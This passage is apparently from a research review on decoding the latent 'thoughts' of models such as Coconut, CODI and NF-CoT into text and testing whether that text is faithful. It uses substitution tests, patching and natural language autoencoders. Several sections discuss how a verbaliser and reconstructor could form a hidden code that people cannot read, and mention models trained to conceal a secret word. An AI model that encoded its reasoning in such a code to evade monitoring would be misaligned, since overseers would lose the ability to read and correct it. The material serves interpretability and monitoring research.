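To go beyond single examples, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search for a known solution among the top ten tokens at each position. It works backwards from the final answer, which has to be on the list at the answer position. The search then looks for the operands of the last step at earlier positions, then for the operands that produced those at positions earlier still, and so on. It ignores operators, which the thoughts rarely decode into. If a number takes several tokens, the search counts the first non-zero integer token as the number, so it accepts "5" for 0.5.

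They ran the search on 1,194 problems from GSM8k-Aug, most of which have several known solutions.

| Problems and models | Operands from the thoughts only | Operands from the question also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, Coconut on GPT-2 | 65% | 93% |
| Correct answers, the other three models | 8–17% | 65–71% |
| Wrong answers, all four models | – | 24–36% |
| Best of five solutions to other problems | – | 2–8% |

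For Coconut on Llama and the two CODI models, the large difference between the columns means that the thoughts mostly hold results, while the operands stay in the question. Shen and colleagues found operands among the question tokens that CODI attends to most when it produces a result. The decoded text may therefore still be sufficient without the operands, since a reader who has the question can look them up too.

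Allowing numbers from the question also makes the search easier to satisfy. If the model correctly answers a one-step problem, both operands are in the question and the result is at the answer position, so the search succeeds without examining any thoughts. For Carmen's problem, the search needs to find only 30 and 40. Shen and colleagues measured the intermediate results more directly. On problems that CODI answered correctly, its top five tokens matched the reference results 97.1% of the time when there was one intermediate result, 83.9% when there were two and 75.0% when there were three.

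The decline continues in longer problems. When numbers from the question were allowed, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete solution in 99% of the two-step problems that Coconut on GPT-2 got right, but only 38% of the five-step ones. For CODI on GPT-2, the figures were 85% and 20%. A substitution test should report its results by number of steps, because a good average could come almost entirely from short problems.

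The 2% to 8% rate for solutions to other problems is meant to show that ten tokens per position aren't enough to spell out arbitrary solutions. This check is weaker than it looks. If the search ran unchanged, a solution to another problem also had to end in a number on the list at the answer position, and most would fail there before the search reached any thought. A stricter control would use wrong solutions that combine the same question's numbers and end in the same answer.

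Some failures come from the search itself. In a problem about three people's crabs, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. The model's thoughts show 36 and 46 but never 76, and it seems to add all three numbers at once. A text made from those thoughts would be complete, even though the search rejects it. In a problem about recycling, the intermediate result 21 is missing, but 210 and 2100 are on the lists. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the vector may hold 21 and the projection may render it badly. In that case, the substituted text would give its reader the wrong number even though the model had the right one.

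### Checking a step by changing the question

A decoded 17 doesn't show which calculation produced it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, proposes calculations and tests them without a known solution. It treats the top integer at a position as the result of a step and lists the ways to get it from numbers in the question, earlier results and integers decoded at an earlier position. It then changes a number in the question, runs the model again and checks whether the decoded result changes as it should if the proposed step is right. It makes three such checks for each step.

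In one of their problems, run on CODI with Llama-3.2-1B, Ali has won 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number given out is 10 times what the two have together. The third vector decodes to 17, which could come from 22−5 or 5+22−10.

| Change to the question | Prediction of 22−5 | Prediction of 5+22−10 | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
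| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22−5 fits all three rows. The pass mark matters because the wrong formula also passes if one successful check out of three is enough.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the method to 460 problems in which all the numbers are distinct and take a single token. When Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, they could verify a complete chain of steps 93% of the time if each step had to pass one check, 84% if it had to pass two and 67% if it had to pass all three. Rates were up to 62 percentage points lower when the model's answer was wrong, which suggests that the model had skipped a step or at least left no readable sign of it. Moving from GPT-2 to Llama made little difference for CODI but lowered Coconut's rates by up to 49 points.

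This is causal evidence about how the question affects the decoded number, not about how that number affects the answer. A number that the model calculates but never uses would pass every check. Dilgren and Wiegreffe "do not claim" that the solutions found by either method are "causally used by the model". Particular caution is needed with Coconut, because its answers seldom followed the inserted thoughts in the twin-problem experiment.

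### The same numbers in control models

Models without latent reasoning also produce decoded intermediate results, so these results aren't a reliable sign of it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tested this on GPT-2 Small. Its main control goes through Coconut's staged training but has learned filler tokens in the thought positions, so no vector is fed back from the output to the input. The study projected the hidden states at those positions onto the vocabulary and counted matches with the intermediate results in the reference solutions. The filler model had more matches overall than CODI. A model trained only on written solutions showed the same alternation between positions with and without results. Untrained GPT-2 scored close to zero, so the projection alone doesn't create the numbers.

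The study also removed the thoughts and measured accuracy on arithmetic:

| Model | With thoughts | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler tokens, Coconut's training | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, altered training order | 30.8% | 39.1% |

The filler model has more readable results than CODI but depends less on the positions where they appear. Readability is therefore a poor guide to dependence. The study's conclusion that readable patterns can't establish a mechanism follows from its evidence.

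The decoded numbers may well be results that the filler model uses, since later positions can attend to them even though no vector is fed back. The control shows only that feedback isn't needed to produce readable results. Feedback does seem to improve accuracy. Hao and colleagues trained a filler version of Coconut that scored 24.1% on GSM8k, compared with 34.1% for Coconut itself and 21.6% for a version with no thoughts.

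Oddly, the model with the altered training order does better without its thoughts. During training it sometimes received examples from other stages of the curriculum, some of which contain written steps. With its thoughts removed it scores 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of the model trained on written solutions, so it may be writing out the solution instead. If so, removing the thoughts doesn't measure what this model can do without reasoning.

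For CODI on GPT-2, the amount of accuracy that decoded text could recover in a substitution test depends on which floor is used. The model scores 10.7% with average thoughts, which leaves more than 30 points to recover, and 25.6% with no thoughts, which leaves about 16. The higher floor is safer to use. For Coconut on GPT-2, the two floors are nearly the same, at 7.1% and 7.7%.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* then asked how much the thoughts can do when the question is misleading. It ran each model on a partner problem with a different answer and inserted the internal states from the original problem at chosen positions. The score compares how far the output probabilities are from the original run with and without the inserted states:

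$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the inserted states fully restore the original output, and 0 means they don't help. On arithmetic, states from any single thought position helped only a little. States from all the thought positions together gave the best recovery for Coconut, CODI and the altered Coconut, even with the wrong question in the prompt. So the thoughts together carry much of what the answer depends on. The altered Coconut's thoughts influence its output just as much, although the model scores higher without them.

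### The claim that latent thoughts are faithful encodings

Chang and colleagues conclude, much more optimistically, that latent thoughts are compressed but faithful encodings of the reasoning steps. As part of their evidence, they averaged the thoughts they matched to each step and trained a linear map to predict, from that average, the hidden state at the end of the corresponding written step. Their introduction describes this as reconstructing textual reasoning steps, but the map outputs a vector rather than text, and they don't test whether a model can answer from that vector.

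The mapped thoughts' cosine similarity to the written-step states was 0.61 higher than that of unmapped thoughts. This comparison is a weak test, because hidden states from the same kind of position often share a large common component, which a map can learn to output without using any information about the problem. Always predicting the average written-step state would be a better baseline. When Chang and colleagues projected the thoughts onto the vocabulary, the top-token accuracy was 0.38, which is well above chance, but the tokens were far from a full record of the steps.

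Their interventions give more reason for doubt:

| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% |
| Insert thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

About nine in ten answers stay the same without any thoughts. Chang and colleagues point instead to a "directional" score of 48.3% for the inserted thoughts, which they interpret as a sign that a reasoning plan moved from one problem to the other. If that score is the share of cases in which the other problem's answer became more likely, 48.3% is about what chance would give.

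Deliberate edits had larger effects. A single small step in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1% of answers. This shows that the vectors can influence the output, but optimisation may find such a direction even if the vector held no reasoning step. In these experiments, the answers depend so little on the latent thoughts that replacing them with an empty readout would leave most answers unchanged, so the evidence doesn't justify calling the decoded text "faithful".

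### Exchanging the number inside a vector

The best evidence that the decoded numbers themselves matter comes from CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe recount, Cywiński and colleagues found that on three-step problems the third and fifth latent vectors store the two intermediate results, and used patching to confirm that the model needs them. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 people and each member then recruits 2 more, so the intermediate results are 8 and 16 and the answer is 24.

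The patching experiment replaced one vector at a time with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when those problems had the same intermediate result as the original problem. When they had a different one, accuracy fell only at the third and fifth vectors. Averaging over different problems should blur almost everything in the vectors except the shared number, so the model seems to use just that number, and a decoded text would have to preserve only the number.

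A stricter version hid the numbers in the question by averaging the model's internal states over 50 versions of each problem. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the problem's own latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Averaged vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, while vectors with different results didn't help. If we treat accuracy without the latent vectors as zero, they restore about 36% (20/55) of the original accuracy on their own, and the rest presumably depends on the question.

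Changing the answer in a predictable way was harder. With a fifth vector that stood for a different number, the model gave the answer implied by that number more often than with a random vector, but not very often. The question still pointed to the original answer, and the model can work out part of the solution from the question alone.

These results come closest to showing that the decoded numbers are sufficient, but only for a narrow class of problems. All the problems came from 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10 and exactly two intermediate results, so the experimenters knew where each result would be. The replacements were also averages of real latent vectors, which CODI normally receives as input. The embedding of the word "16" is a different kind of input, and CODI may not be able to use it.

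CODI's vectors do not contain the final answer, so the answer does not complicate this test. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a study by Liang and Pan which found that CODI calculates the last step at the answer position. An experimenter could therefore put the embeddings of "8" and "16" into the third and fifth slots of the same model, with filler in the others, and compare the accuracy with that of the averaged vectors. If the averaged vectors worked and the embeddings failed, the form of the input would be the cause, since both carry the same two numbers.

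## Turning decoded text back into vectors

If CODI can't use the embedding of the word "16", the experimenter can try re-encoding. If $V$ is the readout and $R$ is the trained network that turns its text back into a vector, the model continues from

$$\hat h = R(V(h))$$

instead of from the original vector $h$.

The model gets the kind of vector it normally takes as input, but the result now depends on $R$, which produces that vector, as well as on the text. If accuracy falls, the text may have lacked necessary information, or $R$ may have failed to use information the text contained. If accuracy holds, $R$ may have used information in the text that a person could not find. $R$ may also have done part of the calculation, since a 500-token description gives it 500 positions at which to compute.

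### Translating messages between agents

Researchers began translating learned vectors before latent reasoning models existed. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied pairs of artificial agents that cooperate by sending each other vectors. In one game, two cars that can't see each other must reach their goals without colliding. The agents develop their own code during training, and there is no existing translation of it.

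Andreas and colleagues built one by comparing beliefs. They treat a vector and a phrase as having the same meaning if both lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. If $x_a$ is what the speaker observes and $x_b$ what the listener observes, a message $z$ produces the belief $\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$. The mismatch between a message $z$ and a candidate translation $z'$ is

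$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\beta(z, X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', X_b)\big)\big],$$

averaged over the situations in which the messages are likely to occur. The translation of a vector is the phrase with the smallest mismatch, chosen from phrases that people used for the same task.

This criterion limits how much reward a translation can lose, even though its definition doesn't involve rewards. Andreas and colleagues prove that, in a simplified game with one message, one action and rewards between 0 and 1, a mismatch of at most $D$ lowers a rational listener's expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. A mismatch of 0.005, for example, lowers it by at most 0.1.

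They use an example to explain why they didn't choose translations directly for reward. One language has a name for each of three shapes, while the other has only a word for "few sides" and a word for "many sides". The listener hears a word and pulls a lever for a large or a small shape. Only "few" makes the listener pull the correct lever for the hexagon, so the translation that earns the reward is false. A substitution test scored only on final answers can likewise favor false text that leads to the right answer.

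*Translating Neuralese* tested its translations by having a listener choose which of two situations a message came from, so guessing scores 0.50. The "human" listener was a simple model fitted to data from people, and it agreed with real people's judgements 77% to 83% of the time. The table combines the paper's scores for naming colours, identifying birds and driving. The "direct" method picks the phrase most likely to occur in the same situations as the vector.

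| Speaker and listener | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, no translation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Human to human model, no translation | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agent to human model, direct | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Agent to human model, belief matching | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Human to agent, direct | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Human to agent, belief matching | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

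Belief matching did best in both directions. For colours, the translated vectors worked slightly better than people's own words. The driving scores were much lower, possibly because phrases of one to three words are too short to express what the cars exchange.

The reward test covered only the driving game. The researchers replayed a recorded human player, translated that player's words into vectors and let a trained agent respond. The agent earned a reward of 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with the direct method and 1.35 with random translations. Two agents using their own code earned 1.93, but it may be impossible for any translation to match that, because the recorded player ignores everything the agent sends. Completing the game hardly depended on the messages, since the agent still completed it 64% of the time with random translations, compared with 67% with belief matching.

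This test re-encodes text that people wrote. It doesn't send an agent's vector through language and back, so it tests $R$ without testing $V$.

### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders are trained to turn vectors into text and that text back into vectors, with both steps trained together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed them to help people inspect what a language model represents internally (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The vectors are activations, each taken from one layer of a model at one token position. They are ordinary intermediate states of models that read and write text, not continuous thoughts.

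The first half, the verbaliser, is a copy of the model under study. Its input is a fixed prompt for a description, with the activation in place of one token's embedding, and it generates four or five short passages. The second half, the reconstructor, is a copy of the model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its last hidden state into the rebuilt activation.

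Training minimises the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. A description gets a higher reward when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it more accurately.

Training two unmodified copies of the model was unstable because the verbaliser had never received an activation as an input and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both copies a warm start by training them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Each summary covered the text leading up to an activation and focused on the information a model would need to predict the next words.

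They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returns the average scores 0, and one that rebuilds every activation exactly scores 1. For autoencoders built on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training, so even the best of them left about a fifth of the variance unexplained.

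The comparison between the original and rebuilt activations ignores their lengths. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) shows that the openly released versions rescale both vectors to the same length, so the reward depends only on the angle between them. An experimenter who puts a rebuilt activation into the model therefore has to set its length separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the original's length, which means that one number doesn't come from the text. A strict substitution test could use an average length instead.

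The design could also be used on continuous thoughts. At about 500 tokens per description, six thoughts would need about 3,000 tokens per problem, which is practical. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on one model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with a noticeable loss only for the largest model. Coconut and CODI change a model more than that, so their thoughts would probably need their own autoencoder. The verbaliser would also have to write better text than GPT-2 Small can, so it couldn't simply be a copy of one of the smallest models.

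### Editing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether changing a description changes what the model writes. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it would normally follow with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the original activation:

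$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \|h\| \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The edit worked about half the time. When it was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the line most often ended in "mouse" or "house". Some completions were garbled.

This is causal evidence that the text describes something the model uses, but it is an easier test than substitution. The original activation stays in place, so the model keeps everything the description left out. Any error the reconstructor makes on both versions also cancels in the subtraction.

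In a stricter test, reported in the appendix, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues completely replaced the original activation with one rebuilt from the edited description. Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently wrote "mouse" when they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning. This is strong evidence that re-encoded text can determine what a model writes, although the same replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6.

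The Opus result shows how a substitution test can mislead. If the model still produces "rabbit" when given a description of a mouse, it would presumably do the same with the unedited description, which would then pass the test without having contributed anything. The model may get its rhyme from other layers or positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for their weaker edit, as well as a reconstruction that was too inaccurate. A test needs both replacements, to check that the unedited description preserves "rabbit" and the edited one produces "mouse".

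In another experiment, they gave Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers and then asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number. They edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random change. This effect is harder to explain as promoting a particular word, because the edit didn't supply the new answer, whereas the rhyme edit supplied "mouse".

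Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the experiment shows a causal connection but question whether it reveals a belief. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. In that case, the experiment shows that $R$ can turn an instruction into a vector but provides less evidence about what the original activation contained. The model's behaviour in this setting was also brittle, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through the public interface.

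### Variance explained and answers preserved

The model may change its answers even when FVE is high, or keep them even when FVE is low. Suppose a thought has only two numbers and takes four values equally often: (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The average is (0, 0), and every thought is at a squared distance of 10 from it. For simplicity, the example doesn't rescale the vectors.

If the text describes only the first number, the reconstructor returns (3, 0) or (−3, 0). The squared error is 1, so the FVE is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If the text describes only the second number, the squared error is 9 and the FVE is 0.1. The model's final answer is yes or no, depending on the sign of one of the numbers, and the answer is a guess when that number is 0.

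| Text describes | FVE | Answers kept if the first number decides | Answers kept if the second number decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.9 | 100% | 50% |
| Second number | 0.1 | 50% | 100% |

The FVE gives more weight to directions in which the vectors vary more, but the model's answer may depend on directions in which they vary very little. In an arithmetic problem, for instance, much of the variation might reflect the topic and sentence structure, while a small part might distinguish an intermediate result of 30 from one of 31. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a reconstruction with an FVE of 0.7 could either keep or lose the information the answer depends on.

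Translations chosen by matching beliefs have less of this problem, because the mismatch measures what a listener would conclude from the message. This let Andreas and colleagues derive a limit on the lost reward. Squared distance between vectors gives no comparable limit unless the experimenter also knows how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction.

Training curves suggest that improving reconstruction can reduce the useful content in the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. In one test, Qwen had to answer problems from the MATH benchmark without written reasoning. The autoencoder described the activation just before the answer, and a judge checked whether the description mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. The score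 rose during the first 100 training steps and then declined through step 500, while reconstruction kept improving. Scores for identifying the period in which a book was written followed the same pattern.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that content that helps more with reconstruction replaces content that helps little. Their MATH test comes close to measuring what a reader of latent reasoning would want to know, although a plausible method isn't necessarily the one the model used. Other scores, including one for revealing a secret word that a model had learned to hide, kept improving for most of training, so the conflict doesn't affect all scores equally.

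Results from the Claude autoencoders suggest something similar, but less strongly. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had a lower FVE than the two Haiku autoencoders throughout training, but it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained known information. Opus differs from the Haiku models in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of FVE.

### How a round trip can succeed without a useful description

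The reconstructor and the verbaliser train together, so they can develop a code that people don't know. The verbaliser might write "The model adds" when an intermediate result is 30 and "The model is adding" when it is 40. A person would see no difference in meaning, but the reconstructor could recover the right number from each sentence.

The training objective doesn't discourage this. In some early runs without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the descriptions degenerate into garbled text even as the FVE increased. The warm start gives the verbaliser a readable style, and a penalty for moving too far from that starting point helps preserve it. The researchers expect that enough further training would produce a hidden code, though they did not observe one in their main runs.

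The verbaliser can also copy the input into its description. The reconstructor consists of the model's own early layers, so it can largely recompute the activation from a description that repeats the original text. Such a description would be accurate and readable but contain nothing about what the model had worked out from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that quoted sentences from the input. Their descriptions had fewer than 500 tokens, so they could not fully copy the many training texts that were longer.

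That limit wouldn't protect a test on grade-school arithmetic. Carmen's problem takes a few dozen tokens, and Coconut computes its thoughts deterministically from the question. A powerful reconstructor could therefore rebuild every thought from a description that simply repeats the question, and the substitution gap would be zero even though the text never mentioned 30 or 40. One control is to give the reconstructor only the question. If the model answers as well from the resulting vectors as from those rebuilt from the description, the description added nothing.

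Existing autoencoders do more than copy the text a model reads. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three versions of the same base model, each with a different secret word, received identical text, but their activations produced three different descriptions.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues found further evidence with word analogies. They combined activations in the manner of "king − man + woman" and had the verbaliser describe the result. At the position of the word itself, the expected fourth word, such as "queen", appeared in 80% to 87% of the descriptions, while the subtracted word almost never appeared. No input text had produced the combined vector, so the verbaliser had no text to copy. The descriptions in both experiments reflect the activation, but such descriptions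 can still repeat much of the input.

### Rewording the text first

A simple check for a hidden code is to have another model reword the description before it goes to the reconstructor. The rebuilt vector should stay nearly the same if the description's meaning carries the information, but rewording should destroy any information carried by the choice of words, such as "adds" rather than "is adding". Lanham and colleagues (2023) similarly reworded a model's written reasoning to see whether its answers depended on the exact phrasing.

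Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded their descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their passages. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. Compressing the description to two or three sentences reduced the FVE substantially, as did making it coherent by removing contradictory claims.

They point out that both changes remove information, so the losses aren't clear evidence of a hidden code. The loss from removing contradictions still matters for a substitution test, because the reconstructor seems to get some of its information from claims that a careful reader would throw out. For example, a person who reads that a poem is about a rabbit and also that it is not would probably disregard one of the claims.

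In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) ran a similar check on one openly released autoencoder. Rewording a description moved the rebuilt vector away from the original activation by only 2.1% as much as switching to a description of another conversation. This result also gives no sign of a private code, although the rewording model wasn't completely independent, since it belonged to the same family as the verbaliser.

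More seriously, the same study found that the rebuilt vectors did not reliably distinguish a description from a copy with one false claim. Denamganaï first compared each description with descriptions of other conversations, and the right description's rebuilt vector was closest to the original activation in all 320 comparisons. He then changed a single claim to make it false of the conversation, keeping at least 96% of the words. The original description's vector was closer than the altered version's only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

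In arithmetic, a single wrong claim can make a readout incorrect. If a description contains 31 where the model computed 30, the reconstructor may return nearly the same vector as it would for 30. The error might then not change the answer, and the wrong description would pass a substitution test. But even a small change in the vector might change the answer, as in the two-number example. Denamganaï measured only the distance between vectors, so his results don't establish which would happen.

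His 60.2% may also understate how well the reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones. The comparison assumes that the unaltered description is true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalisers' descriptions contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant during training. If a claim was already false, there is no reason to expect the original description to give a better reconstruction than one with a different false claim. In their test, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

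Rewording also can't detect a code that uses the claims themselves. Suppose the verbaliser mentions a king whenever an intermediate result is even. Any faithful rewording still mentions the king, so the reconstructor still receives the signal. To detect this, the experimenter could delete claims that are false or irrelevant and check whether the answers change. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims during training by adding rewards for claims that a judge could verify. Using these rewards for the last fifty training steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

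In a full substitution test, the experimenter should measure how rewording affects the model's answers as well as the FVE, because a 2% loss in reconstruction may be harmless or may fall entirely in the direction that determines the answer.

### Latents built to decode into text

Some latent reasoning systems construct their vectors from written reasoning, which gives them both an encoder and a decoder. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (Tu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, NF-CoT, which writes computer programs. An encoder compresses written reasoning into vectors $e$, and a decoder learns to recover the text from them. A normalizing flow, a network that can run backwards without losing information, converts $e$ into another set of vectors, $u$, that the language model can generate more easily one at a time. At test time, the model generates $u$ from the question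 alone, using 64 latent positions, and then writes the program.

NF-CoT solved an average of 68.8% of problems on the first attempt across five programming benchmarks, compared with 55.8% for its base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. An experimenter can read its latents by running the flow backwards to get $e$ and then applying the decoder. Tu and colleagues found examples in which different latents for the same problem led to different correct programs. But they treat the decoded text only as a qualitative probe, "not as faithful natural-language explanations" of how the model reasons.

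That caution is justified even if the decoder recovers written reasoning perfectly. The decoder was trained on vectors that the encoder made from text, whereas at test time the language model generates its own vectors. These may include combinations that no written text would produce, and the decoder will still turn them into fluent sentences.

*Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) describes a model that compresses documents of up to 1,024 tokens into 256 vectors. It recovered 97.4% of one set of news articles word for word, and 82.4% on texts written by GPT-4o. The model doesn't do any reasoning, but these results show that text can be converted to vectors and back with little loss.

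A substitution test decodes a vector into text, then encodes the text back into a vector. The vector can change even when the reverse process, from text to vector and back, always recovers the text. Suppose an encoder turns "add 30 and 40" into the number 0.5, and the decoder produces this sentence for any number between 0 and 1. The sentence always survives encoding and decoding. But if the model generates 0.9, the decoder writes the same sentence and the encoder returns 0.5. Any later step that depended on the difference between 0.9 and 0.5 will go wrong.

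NF-CoT's components make this easy to test. After the model generates its latents, the experimenter can decode them into text, encode the text again, run the flow forwards and have the model write a program from the result. The encoder was trained before the rest of the system, and only to compress text, so it could not have developed a private code with the language model. The random sampling also helps. The question alone doesn't determine which latents the model generates, so a description that only repeats the question can't restore them.

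Checking which program the model writes is a stricter measure than checking whether the program is correct. Suppose that, for the same problem, one set of latents leads to a loop and another leads to a recursive function, and both programs pass every test. The experimenter can swap the two decoded texts and re-encode them. If the text contains what the model used, the re-encoded vectors should lead to the same approach as the latents the text was decoded from.

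## The reverse test, with latent thoughts in place of written reasoning

Some studies replace written reasoning with latent thoughts and measure how much the model's later output changes. This tests the common claim that a few latent vectors can serve the same purpose as the steps a model would otherwise write.

### The causality condition and its score

Seddik and Fard turn the claim into a condition. Let $x$ be the question, $u$ the reasoning the model has written, $v$ the text that follows it, and $\mathbf{T}$ the latent thoughts that replace $u$. The thoughts meet the condition, which they call causality, if

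$$P(v \mid [x; u]) = P(v \mid [x; \mathbf{T}]).$$

In their example, the question is whether 13 is prime, $u$ is the explanation that no integer from 2 to 12 divides it, and $v$ is "Therefore, 13 is prime." Replacing the explanation with the latent thoughts must not change the probability of any possible continuation.

Real thoughts won't meet this condition exactly, so Seddik and Fard measure how far they miss it. They feed the model the actual tokens of $v$ one at a time in both runs and compare its predictions for each of the $n$ tokens:

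$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{T}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid [x;u], v_{<t})\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid [x;\mathbf{T}], v_{<t})\big).$$

They then compare this error with the error when nothing stands between the question and $v$:

$$R(\mathbf{T}) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{T})}{\mathrm{KL}(\varnothing)}.$$

The score is 1 if the thoughts have the same effect as the written reasoning, 0 if they do only as well as an empty space, and negative if they do worse. It has the same form as the recovered share, but uses the written reasoning as the standard to match.

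Suppose $v$ is a single word, either "prime" or "composite". The model gives "prime" a probability of 0.9 after the written explanation and 0.5 with no explanation, so $\mathrm{KL}(\varnothing)$ is 0.368.

| Probability of "prime" with the thoughts | KL(T) | R(T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.037 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.144 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.794 | −1.16 |

The second row shows that $R$ doesn't measure accuracy. Those thoughts make the model assign the right answer a higher probability than it did with the text, which lowers their score.

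The choice of $v$ also matters. For models without latent training, Seddik and Fard score the last 32 tokens of the output. For models with it, they score only the answer segment. These tokens often just state a conclusion, so thoughts that contain the conclusion but none of the steps could score well. A high $R$ therefore doesn't show that the reasoning was recovered, although Seddik and Fard call $R$ the "reasoning recovered".

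### An audit of six methods

Seddik and Fard applied the score to three methods that need no training: Soft Thinking, Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise, and Latent Thinking, which feeds hidden states back as Coconut does, but to a model not trained to use them. They ran each method with 1 to 128 latent steps on five open-weight models and the 23 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a benchmark designed to be hard. The table shows $R$ in per cent at the best number of steps. The figure after each slash is $R$ for the same number of thoughts taken from another question in the same task.

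| Model | Soft Thinking | With noise | Latent Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.5 / 3.0 | 2.9 / 3.2 | 16.0 / 16.2 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 1.9 / 4.4 | 3.2 / 8.0 | 34.2 / 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | −16.7 / −16.0 | −17.1 / −16.7 | 9.3 / 9.4 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | −13.5 / −13.3 | −13.9 / −13.8 | 8.8 / 8.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17.5 / 16.6 | 14.0 / 14.0 | 2.7 / 3.5 |

A model's own latent thoughts never beat those from another question by more than 0.9 points, so the little they recover isn't specific to the problem. A comparison with random vectors alone would have hidden this. On GPT-OSS, random vectors score −48%, while Soft Thinking scores 17.5% with the model's own thoughts and 16.6% with thoughts from another question. Extra steps could also make the results much worse. Latent Thinking on Llama-3.1 8B fell from 16% at one step to −358% at 128, where the error was more than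 four and a half times as large as with nothing in place of the written reasoning.

However, the audit puts Soft Thinking at a disadvantage. At most 128 thoughts, computed from the question alone, had to replace nearly all of an output whose median length ranged from about 2,000 characters in one model to 19,000 in another. In normal use, Soft Thinking runs for roughly as long as written reasoning would. The scores show that a short run can't replace a long text, but they provide little evidence about whether a full-length run could.

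$R$ also has a ceiling unrelated to the quality of the thoughts, because each question had up to eight written outputs but only one set of thoughts per method. When asked whether a man had caused a circuit breaker to fail, Llama-3.3 70B concluded "Yes" in one output and "No" in another, so no single set of thoughts could match both.

The other half of the audit uses GSM8K to test three methods trained for latent reasoning: CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR. CoLaR samples each latent step from a learned distribution and learns when to stop.

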